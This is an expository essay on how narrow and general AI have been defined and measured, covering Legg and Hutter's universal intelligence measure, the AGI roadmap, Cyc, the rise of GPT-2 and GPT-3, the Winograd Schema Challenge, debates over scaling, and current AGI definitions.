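| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
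| Total | | | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

By this measure, the generalist is three and a half times as intelligent as the specialist, even though it is only half as good at the specialist's task. The measure thus expresses the critics' complaint about narrow AI mathematically. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue. Chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, so even excellent play adds little to the program's total. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. They add that if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until people reprogrammed it.

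### The limits of the formula

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate *K* in general. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the measure's two major limitations. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Υ as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and offers a version that a computer can estimate.

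Legg and Hutter knew this and thought it acceptable in a definition. They compared their definition to that of a random sequence, which is exact even though no finite set of tests can prove that a given sequence meets it. Testers can still check for many kinds of pattern and improve their tests over time. Similarly, Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments.

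The value of *K* also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Suppose that on a different machine environment C needs only 1 bit and A needs 3. The specialist's total rises from 0.125 to 0.5 while the generalist's stays at 0.4375, so the specialist now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed. A mathematical result limits how much the lengths can differ between machines, but a difference of 2 bits is enough to reverse the ranking here. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple, but they admitted that they had no elegant solution.

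The weights are a problem even when the machine stays the same. In the table, a specialist that scored 1 in environment A alone would get 0.5 and beat the generalist. A measure designed to detect breadth can thus rank a specialist above a generalist if the specialist's environment is easy to describe. The full sum has infinitely many environments instead of three, but the simplest still count for most. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports the criticism that the measure gives very high weight to the simplest problems and uses this weighting in place of an actual measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves note that complexity and difficulty can differ. An environment may be enormously complicated and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

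The formula may also measure the wrong kind of generality. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. They wondered whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms. Adams and colleagues wrote that even if everyone accepted the formula, it would not help with the "human-level" part of their aim, because human intelligence is biased towards the kinds of environment in which people develop, and nobody had formally described those environments. Nilsson wanted a machine that could learn to be a paralegal or a roofer's helper, and its performance in a random sample of computable worlds would be very weak evidence of that ability.

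Wang also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on resources. The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that considers every possible environment before each move. No computer could run it. By Wang's definition, AIXI would hardly be intelligent, because it never has to manage with too little computing power. Legg and Hutter answered that resource limits do not belong in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Wang could reply that people seldom consider trying every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem, even when it works. No experiment will settle this conflict between two of the field's best-known definitions, because it is about what the word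 "intelligence" should mean.

### The roadmap

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a route to human-level AGI. The workshop led to the article by Adams and colleagues, who wanted systems with general intelligence as broad as people's and hoped a shared plan would let groups with very different methods compare their work. Goertzel was a co-author, so he had by then accepted "human-level" as at least a working target.

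The group admitted that its roadmap initially lacked both a known starting point and an agreed destination, so it borrowed from the study of child development. One axis of its map follows the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how children progress from sensing and moving to abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who stressed what children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture. The researchers then placed milestones, which they called scenarios, on the map, with Nilsson's goal at the far corner.

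| Milestone | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including ones its developers have never seen, from the picture, sound and score |
| Preschool | Play, talk and learn in a real or simulated nursery, as a robot or a virtual character |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum, from picture books onwards, and pass children's assessments |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story as a film sequence, or describe a film in words |
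| School | Attend a real high school class through an on-screen character, and make progress like a student |
| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee the way the householder likes it |
| Human-level AGI | Learn any of the thousands of jobs that people can do |

The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever pass it. The householder must have no connection with the robot's builders. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old who had practised for a week in various homes could do it almost anywhere. They thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only economical way to pass was to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore. That assumes training data is scarce. A company with enough money might train a robot in thousands of kitchens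 until it could make coffee in any home, even if it still couldn't fold a towel.

Each scenario was to be divided into tasks. In one task, a system watches Ben put a ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The right answer is the red box, so the system must keep track of what Sam believes as well as where the ball is.

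The researchers settled for what they called a pragmatic goal because they could not agree on anything more exact and thought human abilities too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure. They listed 14 areas of competence, from perception to social interaction, but called the list intuitive. They also refused to set out in their roadmap the order in which a system should acquire these abilities. Researchers who worked on robots or neural networks tended to start with perception and movement, while those who favoured logic tended to start with language and reasoning. Any fixed order would have favoured one side, so leaving it open kept the group together.

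Some scenarios also let people do part of the work. In the school scenario, hidden staff could recognise speech and gestures for the system if no program was good enough, though students were not supposed to know. McCarthy had complained about this habit of leaving part of the problem to people. Adams and colleagues defended it as a temporary measure, arguing that without it nobody could study classroom learning until someone had solved vision.

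They addressed the weakness that would let a thousand narrow programs together pass Nilsson's employment test. They called it the "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that selects one of many separate routines. They proposed setting a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in surroundings that the builders could not study beforehand, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook. A collection of routines might still pass, they conceded, but since many of the tasks involved learning, the routines would have to be good at learning.

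They suggested that a system that did well on tasks from half of the competence areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and that one that managed 90 per cent would have almost reached the goal. They did not claim that these figures were precise. Most of the tasks and all of the scoring rules still had to be written, and the article ends with a request for other AGI researchers to help write them.

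## Does specialised work add up to general intelligence?

The AGI researchers who drew up the roadmap assumed that general intelligence needed its own research programme. The complaint of Nilsson, McCarthy, Minsky and Winston depends on much the same premise. If chess programs, speech recognisers and photograph classifiers were going to add up to a general machine anyway, then a field of specialists was already working towards the original goal and did not need to change course.

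In its strong form, the premise is that specialised results never help to produce general intelligence. Wang reported something close to this when he wrote that many AGI researchers thought conventional AI was moving in the wrong direction altogether. The weak form is that specialised results help but are not enough, because somebody also has to work on generality itself. This was roughly Nilsson's position, since he wanted a general system that would use narrow programs as tools.

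The history of today's general-purpose systems can test both claims. If specialised results never help, benchmark research should have contributed nothing to these systems. If specialised results help but are not enough, people who were deliberately trying to make machines general should also have contributed.

### Parts, programs and methods

The rival view is that specialised work does add up to general intelligence. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus describes three revolutions in AI that had already led to widely used products. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and translation. Knowledge graphs, large stores of facts in a form that software can use, supported search engines, and Google's held 70 billion facts about more than a billion things. Automated reasoning helped Amazon's engineers find faults in their designs,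 including some that appeared only after a sequence of more than 30 events. Forbus expected a fourth revolution, "integrated intelligence", to build on the other three.

Forbus also points out the main difficulty, which is that the most spectacular reasoning programs start work only after somebody has translated the problem into exact terms. That person has already decided which facts count, so the situation is, in McCarthy's vocabulary, already bounded. Knowledge graphs have a similar limit because companies and scientists build them for particular purposes. A genomics graph contains no films, and a search engine's graph contains no detailed genomes. Joining the two would give a machine more facts, but not the ability to decide which of them matter in a new situation.

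Finished programs have been hard to reuse as well. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, calls transferring ability from one task to another the fundamental challenge in AI. He says applying the work on Deep Blue to anything else proved much harder than winning at chess. IBM hoped to turn Watson, its quiz champion, into something like a physician, but ended up with assistants for routine medical tasks.

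Methods have carried over from one task to another much better than programs have. Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that the connections can be adjusted to reduce it. Researchers have used it to train networks that read handwriting, play Go, predict the shapes of proteins and write text. None of those networks could do another's job, but researchers learned more from each success about how to train the next one. This is the most plausible version of the accumulation argument, and it does not require anyone to combine specialised programs, such as one for chess and one for medicine.

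### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried a more direct route in 1984, when he started the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to give a computer common sense by having people write it down. His staff wrote facts in formal logic, much as McCarthy had proposed for the Advice Taker. These were facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as the fact that dead people do not go shopping. Lenat expected that once the program had enough of these facts, it would learn the rest largely by reading.

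By 2017, after well over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held more than 20 million rules and other statements. Forbus calls it the knowledge graph with the most inferential knowledge, meaning general knowledge from which software can draw new conclusions. For example, from the fact that Rex is a dog and the general knowledge that dogs are often affectionate and people often keep pets for affection, software can conclude that Rex may well be somebody's pet.

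Cyc is a test of whether working directly on generality is enough, because it was neither a narrow program nor a contest entry. In a 2008 *AI Magazine* article based on a 2006 talk, Lenat listed ten things that he thought had held AI back. Since the 1980s he had argued that researchers were avoiding the slow job of giving machines common sense and hoping for a shortcut, such as a program that would learn everything from very little.

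Lenat was right about what was missing, but training language models on ordinary text turned out to be a quicker way to supply it. A person can still inspect Cyc's rules, which is the advantage McCarthy saw in logic. Companies have spent far more on language models than anyone spent on Cyc, which arguably makes the comparison unfair. But they spent the money because each larger model visibly did more things than the last, and investors never had a comparable reason to fund Cyc.

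### From photographs to text

The research that led to general-purpose systems included work on ordinary benchmarks. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, and programs in its annual competition sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, was as narrow as any expert system. It could label a photograph of a leopard but could not answer a question such as whether leopards are safe to touch.

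AlexNet contributed to more general AI less directly. Its results led many researchers to believe that large networks worked well when trained on large datasets using graphics processors. People also found that they could reuse parts of a network trained on ImageNet for other visual tasks, because its early layers detected edges and textures that appear in almost any picture. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three builders, later co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the paper on its language model GPT-2.

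Language modelling, the task of predicting the next word, had an equally modest start. Speech recognition researchers used it to choose between phrases that sound alike. "Grade A" and "grey day" sound nearly identical, but only "grade A" is likely to come before "eggs". By the 2010s language modelling had its own standard datasets and rankings. Researchers scored models by perplexity, where lower is better. A model has a perplexity of 20 if it is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. The rankings had nothing to do with general intelligence.

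Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, aimed to use this task for a broader purpose. They described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists", a criticism similar to Nilsson's in 1995, and suspected that training on one task at a time was a major cause. The usual remedy was to train one program on several labelled datasets, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 tasks. Radford and colleagues reasoned that each task served as only one example for learning to handle tasks in general, and that learning programs need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. Building that many datasets by hand was impractical.

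They looked instead for tasks that people had already written out. They collected the text of about eight million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that other users had rated well. Another team had trained its model on pages chosen for their similarity to a particular test of common sense. Radford and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to avoid "making assumptions about the tasks to be performed ahead of time". This aim is close to the condition Nilsson set for his office robot.

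The largest of their models, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion adjustable values, or parameters. Without further training, it beat the best previous results on seven of eight language modelling datasets. One of these, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read much of what came before. GPT-2 raised the best accuracy for a language model from 19 per cent to 53 per cent, or 63 per cent with a simple filter on its answers. It also matched or beat three of four other systems at answering questions about a document, although those systems had learned from more than 127,000 examples and GPT-2 had seen none. It did worse than earlier models on a dataset whose sentences had been shuffled, which removed the long-range structure it had learned to use.

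OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the amount of training text was the same for all eight, comparing them gives a fairly direct measure of how much size improves performance.

GPT-3 could pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given "cow: calf, sheep: lamb, horse:", for example, it could continue with "foal". *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this in-context learning and distinguishes cases where the user gives no examples, one example or a few. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with the size of the model, and rose faster when the model had a few examples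 to work from. GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks but not on others, including two well-known tests of language understanding. GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to learn in context. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came "merely from scaling" the model and its data.

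Some experts were less impressed by GPT-3. Forbus wrote that its text was often incoherent as a whole and often wrong, and that it had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. In spring 2022 Shadbolt still described AI systems as "singular task-achieving architectures" and thought AGI was unlikely to come soon, although the same essay says that people could adapt GPT-3 to a wide range of tasks. These criticisms of GPT-3 were reasonable, but they were a poor basis for predicting its successors, which became far more coherent while keeping the same basic design.

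### Why predicting text can produce breadth

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(*x*) = p(*s*₁) × p(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × p(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

Here *x* is the text and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are its tokens. In training, each token carries a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is larger when *p* is lower. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty.

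Suppose a web page contains the words "seven boxes of six eggs make 42". A model that has learned only that a number should come next might give "42" a probability of 2 per cent, for a training penalty of 5.6 bits. A model that can multiply might give it 90 per cent, for a penalty of 0.15 bits. Training therefore favours learning to multiply, even though no one set that as a goal. It also favours any other ability that helps to predict text. Learning the rules of chess makes records of games easier to predict, and keeping track of what each character believes makes a quarrel in a novel easier to predict.

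Writers often translate a word or phrase in passing, and Radford and colleagues give examples from their training data. One page quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French", followed by the French word. A reader who knows French can predict that word.

There is also a more theoretical argument. A system that does one task needs only an input to produce an output. A general system also needs a description of the task, because the same English sentence might need translating or summarising. The description, input and output can all be written as text, for example as an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. A model that predicted all text perfectly would also predict the French sentence, so it could do every task that people have written down in this way.

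The argument assumes a network that predicts text perfectly, so it does not guarantee that a real network will learn to translate. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that learning this way was much slower than learning from labelled examples, which helps explain why the size of the network and the quantity of text mattered so much. GPT-2 could still have improved its predictions on its training text when its builders stopped training it, and such a network probably gains more from learning rules that help with many pages than from memorising any one page.

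Training a model to predict text rewards it for imitating people's mistakes, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers. Text also covers some human abilities much better than others. For example, training a model on millions of words about riding a bicycle gives it no practice at balancing.

In earlier programs, a few engineers decided which facts mattered. Language models are trained on text from millions of writers who unknowingly contributed to them, and the models cover many subjects largely because those writers did.

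### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Meanwhile, researchers who cared about common sense had built a test that they thought statistical methods could not pass. Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed it, and *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set out the full version in 2012. They meant it to replace Turing's imitation game, which they thought rewarded evasion and jokes.

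Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", it means the suitcase. The two sentences form a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, whose doctoral thesis had used a pair of sentences about town councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either fear or advocate violence.

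The sentences come in pairs to stop programs from doing well with simple shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program should score about 50 per cent. The rules also excluded sentences that give the answer away, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", where a program need only know that pills cannot be pregnant.

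Levesque and colleagues called the test "Google-proof" and wrote that access to a large collection of English text "would likely not help much". They thought McCarthy's approach was the most likely way to pass, but added that the test did not depend on it, and that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

Statistical methods did work better, as the scores show. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and people get about 95 per cent.

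| Date | What was tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best of six entries in the only public contest, on 60 pronoun questions | 58% |
| 2018 | First system to beat chance on the original collection | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | A pre-trained language model with further training on similar questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A larger language model, RoBERTa, with more such training | 90.1% |

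The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the others come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Most of the other contestants in 2016 used hand-written knowledge, the method that the test's creators favoured, but they wrote only what the published examples required. Their programs did no better than chance on new questions, which made them the narrowest entries.

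People had warned the creators that somebody would pass the test without solving the underlying problem. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis that the challenge would encourage "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and draw attention away from understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5 per cent.

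Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not test common sense adequately. Part of their evidence is other researchers' finding that 37 of 273 sentences had answers that could be guessed from simple word associations. For example, people talk about repairing a roof much more often than about repairing a tree. This flaw can explain only a little of the result, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent.

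Training on similar questions is a more serious problem. The model with the highest score was trained on about 44,000 such sentences, written by paid online workers, and a program can learn a good deal about a type of question from that many examples. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring and the training to correct for this and other flaws, the performance of existing models dropped significantly. However, they tested models with question-specific training, so their result is less informative about later models that had none.

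The test's creators originally wrote that anything which answered correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that people would call thinking. They later admitted that they had been wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to do so too. The objections to the test came years before any program passed it, which weakens the accusation that its creators changed their standard because a program had met it.

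Kocijan and colleagues also said they would have been convinced by larger tasks with less tidy scoring, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or "carrying out a new task from verbal instructions". Language models now do both every day for a great many people. The models still make mistakes that no adult would, but doing these tasks is much better evidence of common sense than a score of 90.1 per cent on pronouns was.

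The challenge therefore offers evidence for both sides. It supports the critics because a model tuned to answer pronoun questions was still specialised, even if it passed the test. But it also counts against them, because the model's broad underlying ability came from predicting text, which had itself been a specialised benchmark task, and not from the hand-written knowledge that the test's creators had expected to work.

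### Models that call tools

Language models can now use other programs, which makes them the best available test of Nilsson's habile systems. A developer gives the model a written description of a tool and its inputs. To use the tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues. Requests and results are both text, so a model that predicts text can handle them without a new mechanism. AAAI (2025) lists calculators, citation indexes and programs for formal reasoning among the tools in use.

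A vet might ask a language model how much of a drug to give a dog that weighs 44 pounds. The clinic's dose calculator takes weights in kilograms, so the model converts the weight to 20 kilograms, sends it to the calculator and reports the dose. If the model had sent 44, the calculator would have returned more than twice the correct dose, just as MYCIN accepted a man's amniocentesis. A habile system should notice that the dose looks wrong for a dog of that size. Language models often catch such errors, but not reliably enough for the vet to stop checking.

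The models fit most of Nilsson's description. They choose a tool, prepare its input, judge its output and learn to use an unfamiliar one by reading about it. They fit least well on memory. A model's parameters usually don't change while people are using it, so it will repeat a mistake next week unless a person or the model has saved a note about it. The models also go further than he described, because they can often write a tool when no suitable one exists.

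In 2008, Nilsson asked whether some combination of AI's specialised skills would add up to human-level AI. The way language models use tools suggests that these skills do not add up by themselves. Installing a dose calculator, a chess program and a route planner on a computer does not make it any better at deciding which of them a worried dog owner needs. A language model without its tools is worse at arithmetic and has no access to recent news, but it can still attempt nearly everything it could before, whereas tools without a model need a person to choose between them. Nilsson was right that the general part would have to come from somewhere other than the tools, but he gave no reason to expect it to come from language models, which were then a component of speech recognisers.

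### Who supplied what

No single group can take credit for the ingredients of GPT-3.

| Ingredient | Who developed it, and why |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Speech recognition researchers, to choose between similar sounds |
| Training methods for deep networks | Neural network researchers, who tried them on digits and photographs |
| Graphics processors | Chip makers, for video games |
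| The transformer | Google researchers, for machine translation |
| The training text | People who wrote books and web pages for their own reasons |
| Very large scale, and tests without task-specific training | OpenAI, in pursuit of more general systems |

The table is enough to reject the claim that specialised results never help. Nobody could have built GPT-3 without the steps listed there, most of which came from people working on particular tasks or products. Mainstream benchmarks showed that each step was an improvement.

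The last row supports the weaker claim, that somebody also had to work on generality. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated mission of solving intelligence. When OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory in December 2015, they said that human-level AI might one day come within reach, and that a leading research institution should then put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Both laboratories aimed for general intelligence from the beginning and were willing to spend large sums on systems with no obvious use. A company that wanted only a better translator had little reason to train a model on all kinds of data and test what else it could do.

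DeepMind aimed to build general intelligence but became famous for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which each do one thing. Its early arcade-game program used the same learning method for many games, but engineers trained a separate network for each. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play arcade games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did few of these things especially well.

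Mainstream researchers were also moving in the same direction for their own reasons. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that broke records on a range of language tests. Its builders trained it once on a large amount of text and then adjusted it separately for each task. They did not need a theory of general intelligence, because broad training gave better scores on narrow tests. BERT still needed labelled examples for every new task. OpenAI removed that requirement and paid for the larger models that made this possible. Somebody else might well have done the same a few years later. The weak form of the premise is therefore plausible but unproven, since nobody can test how the field would have developed in the 2010s without OpenAI and DeepMind.

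The critics were right that the aim of general intelligence mattered, and that narrow programs would not combine into a general one on their own. But the main route to generality turned out to be quite different from what most of them had recommended, including McCarthy's logic, Lenat's hand-written facts, Minsky's catalogue of ways to think and Winston's rules for understanding stories. Nilsson's educable system came closest, because he wanted the machine to be able to learn new jobs and left fairly open how it would do so.

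### Whether scaling is enough

In 2004, McCarthy asked whether "more of the same" would produce human-level AI, and answered no. Many researchers have since given the same answer about a different technology. AAAI's March 2025 report, *Future of AI Research*, came from a panel of 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks, Selman, Russell and Forbus, and included a survey of the wider AI community. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

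Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as the view of 76 per cent of 475 researchers about scaling up large language models. But the question in fact covered all current approaches, which makes the answer more sweeping, and probably fewer than 475 people answered it, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 per cent of the 475 answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If about as many people answered the AGI question as answered those on reasoning, the 76 per cent would be about 200 people rather than 361.

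The respondents were not a random sample either. About 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave a company. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America. Academics seldom have the computing power to train the largest models, so they may have underrated what scale can do. Researchers at the companies that train these models know more about what scale can do, but they also have money and reputations at stake.

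The survey also asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, such as logic and explicit rules, and 61.8 per cent of respondents said at least half. This result is harder to interpret because it is not clear how anyone would measure the share, though it seems to support McCarthy. For example, if a neural network writes a mathematical proof and a small logic program checks every line, the program does very little of the computing but provides most of the reason to trust the proof.

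Since the survey, the leading models have become far better at mathematics, programming and long tasks, and scores on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, have risen steeply. Whether this proves the 76 per cent wrong depends on what counts as scaling up a current approach. Developers made models larger, but also trained them to reason at length, connected them to tools and set them to work in teams. These techniques all existed in some form in March 2025. The pessimists underestimated existing methods if these techniques count as scaling, but may have been right that size alone would not be enough if they count as new ideas. Neither reading means that AGI has arrived by the standard of Nilsson's employment test, which includes jobs such as roofer's helper and home health aide.

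At the opposite extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, the co-author of the textbook that had summarised the critics' complaint, wrote in 2023 that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Another 2026 paper, whose title begins with the word *Position*, quotes them and disagrees. It accepts that scaling works but argues that the returns are diminishing and that systems of many cooperating agents are a better route. The point about diminishing returns fairly describes the usual pattern. If every tenfold increase in computing cuts a model's prediction error by a tenth, the second cut takes ten times as much computing as the first. But a small fall in prediction error can still greatly improve what the model can do, as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

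*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, still calls whether scaling is sufficient arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasts. One group of sceptics goes beyond the survey question and doubts that current systems could even invent the designs that would replace them. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will carry over to really new tasks.

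## How narrow and general AI are told apart today

People can disagree about whether a current AI system is general even when they agree about everything it does, because they use different criteria. Some researchers rate the range and level of a system's abilities. Others measure how efficiently it learns new skills, and others still compare its mental abilities with a person's. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, and European law has its own category of general-purpose models.

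### Range and level

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on two scales, generality and performance. On the generality scale, a narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The performance scale has five levels.

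| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

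Above the lowest level, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so one that writes English is measured against people who are fluent in it. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues used this rule to answer Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris's group agreed that generality was crucial, but said that a model whose code is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

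The rating depends on what "most" means. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on seven tasks out of ten. If testers require 70 per cent of tasks, it is a competent AGI, but if they require 90 per cent, it is only an emerging one. Morris and colleagues expected the right share to be very high, but they did not specify it or list the tasks. They thought no list could be complete, so testers would have to keep adding new tasks. Nilsson had used the same idea for his office robot.

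Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead of two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had five grades for performance but classed systems only as narrow or general. Their levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. This is a clear improvement, because the two-way split has no good place for a program that could do all the paperwork in a law firm and nothing else. Such a program would be far broader than Stockfish and far narrower than ChatGPT.

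### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, objected to judging intelligence by skill at all. A developer can buy skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge and practice, so a high score may reveal little about the system's ability to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training. Without those parts, the credit for reaching a given level of skill at one task is

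credit = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the system's training examples. Priors are the information about the task that the system had before training, including anything its builders put in, and experience is the information it gained during training.

Suppose two systems learn the same game, which has a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 to play well, so its credit is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs experience of 1.1, so its credit is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5. They end up playing equally well, but the first earns four times the credit. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't divide by priors and experience, so an agent that does well in many environments scores highly regardless of how much its builders told it beforehand. Nobody can calculate Chollet's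 quantities or Legg and Hutter's measure exactly.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt is reasonable, because an elderly doctor who is slow to learn a new card game may still be the best in the hospital at diagnosing patients.

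### A profile of mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century analysing which mental abilities go together in people. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the resulting Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and weighted each at 10 per cent. A system that passes every test scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI. In October 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent.

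GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, but zero for storing long-term memories. One test of this is to show the system a film and ask about its main conflict a week later. The scores are old. In August 2026 the project's page still listed only these two models, though OpenAI had released several better ones by then.

The total score can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 per cent and still be badly impaired in practice. They recommend publishing the whole profile, and say the score does not directly predict how much work a system can automate.

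An advantage of using an existing theory is that, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, psychologists fixed the list of abilities before the argument about AGI began, so a developer cannot pass by excelling at only a favourable subset. But the paper also notes that covering ten known abilities is different from coping with new conditions, which Chollet's definition puts first.

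Google DeepMind has a similar scheme with a different list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide thinking into ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it beat, for example 62% for reasoning and 30% for attention. A score below the median on even one faculty would mean a significant weakness. The paper profiles only imaginary systems because several faculties, including learning, still lack good tests.

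### Economic output and European law

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a stricter standard than Nilsson's employment test. Morris and colleagues like the focus on results but see two problems. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. The definition also seems to require that somebody uses the system. If a regulator banned a program that could run a pharmacy, the program would do no economically valuable work, although it would be as capable as before.

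The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

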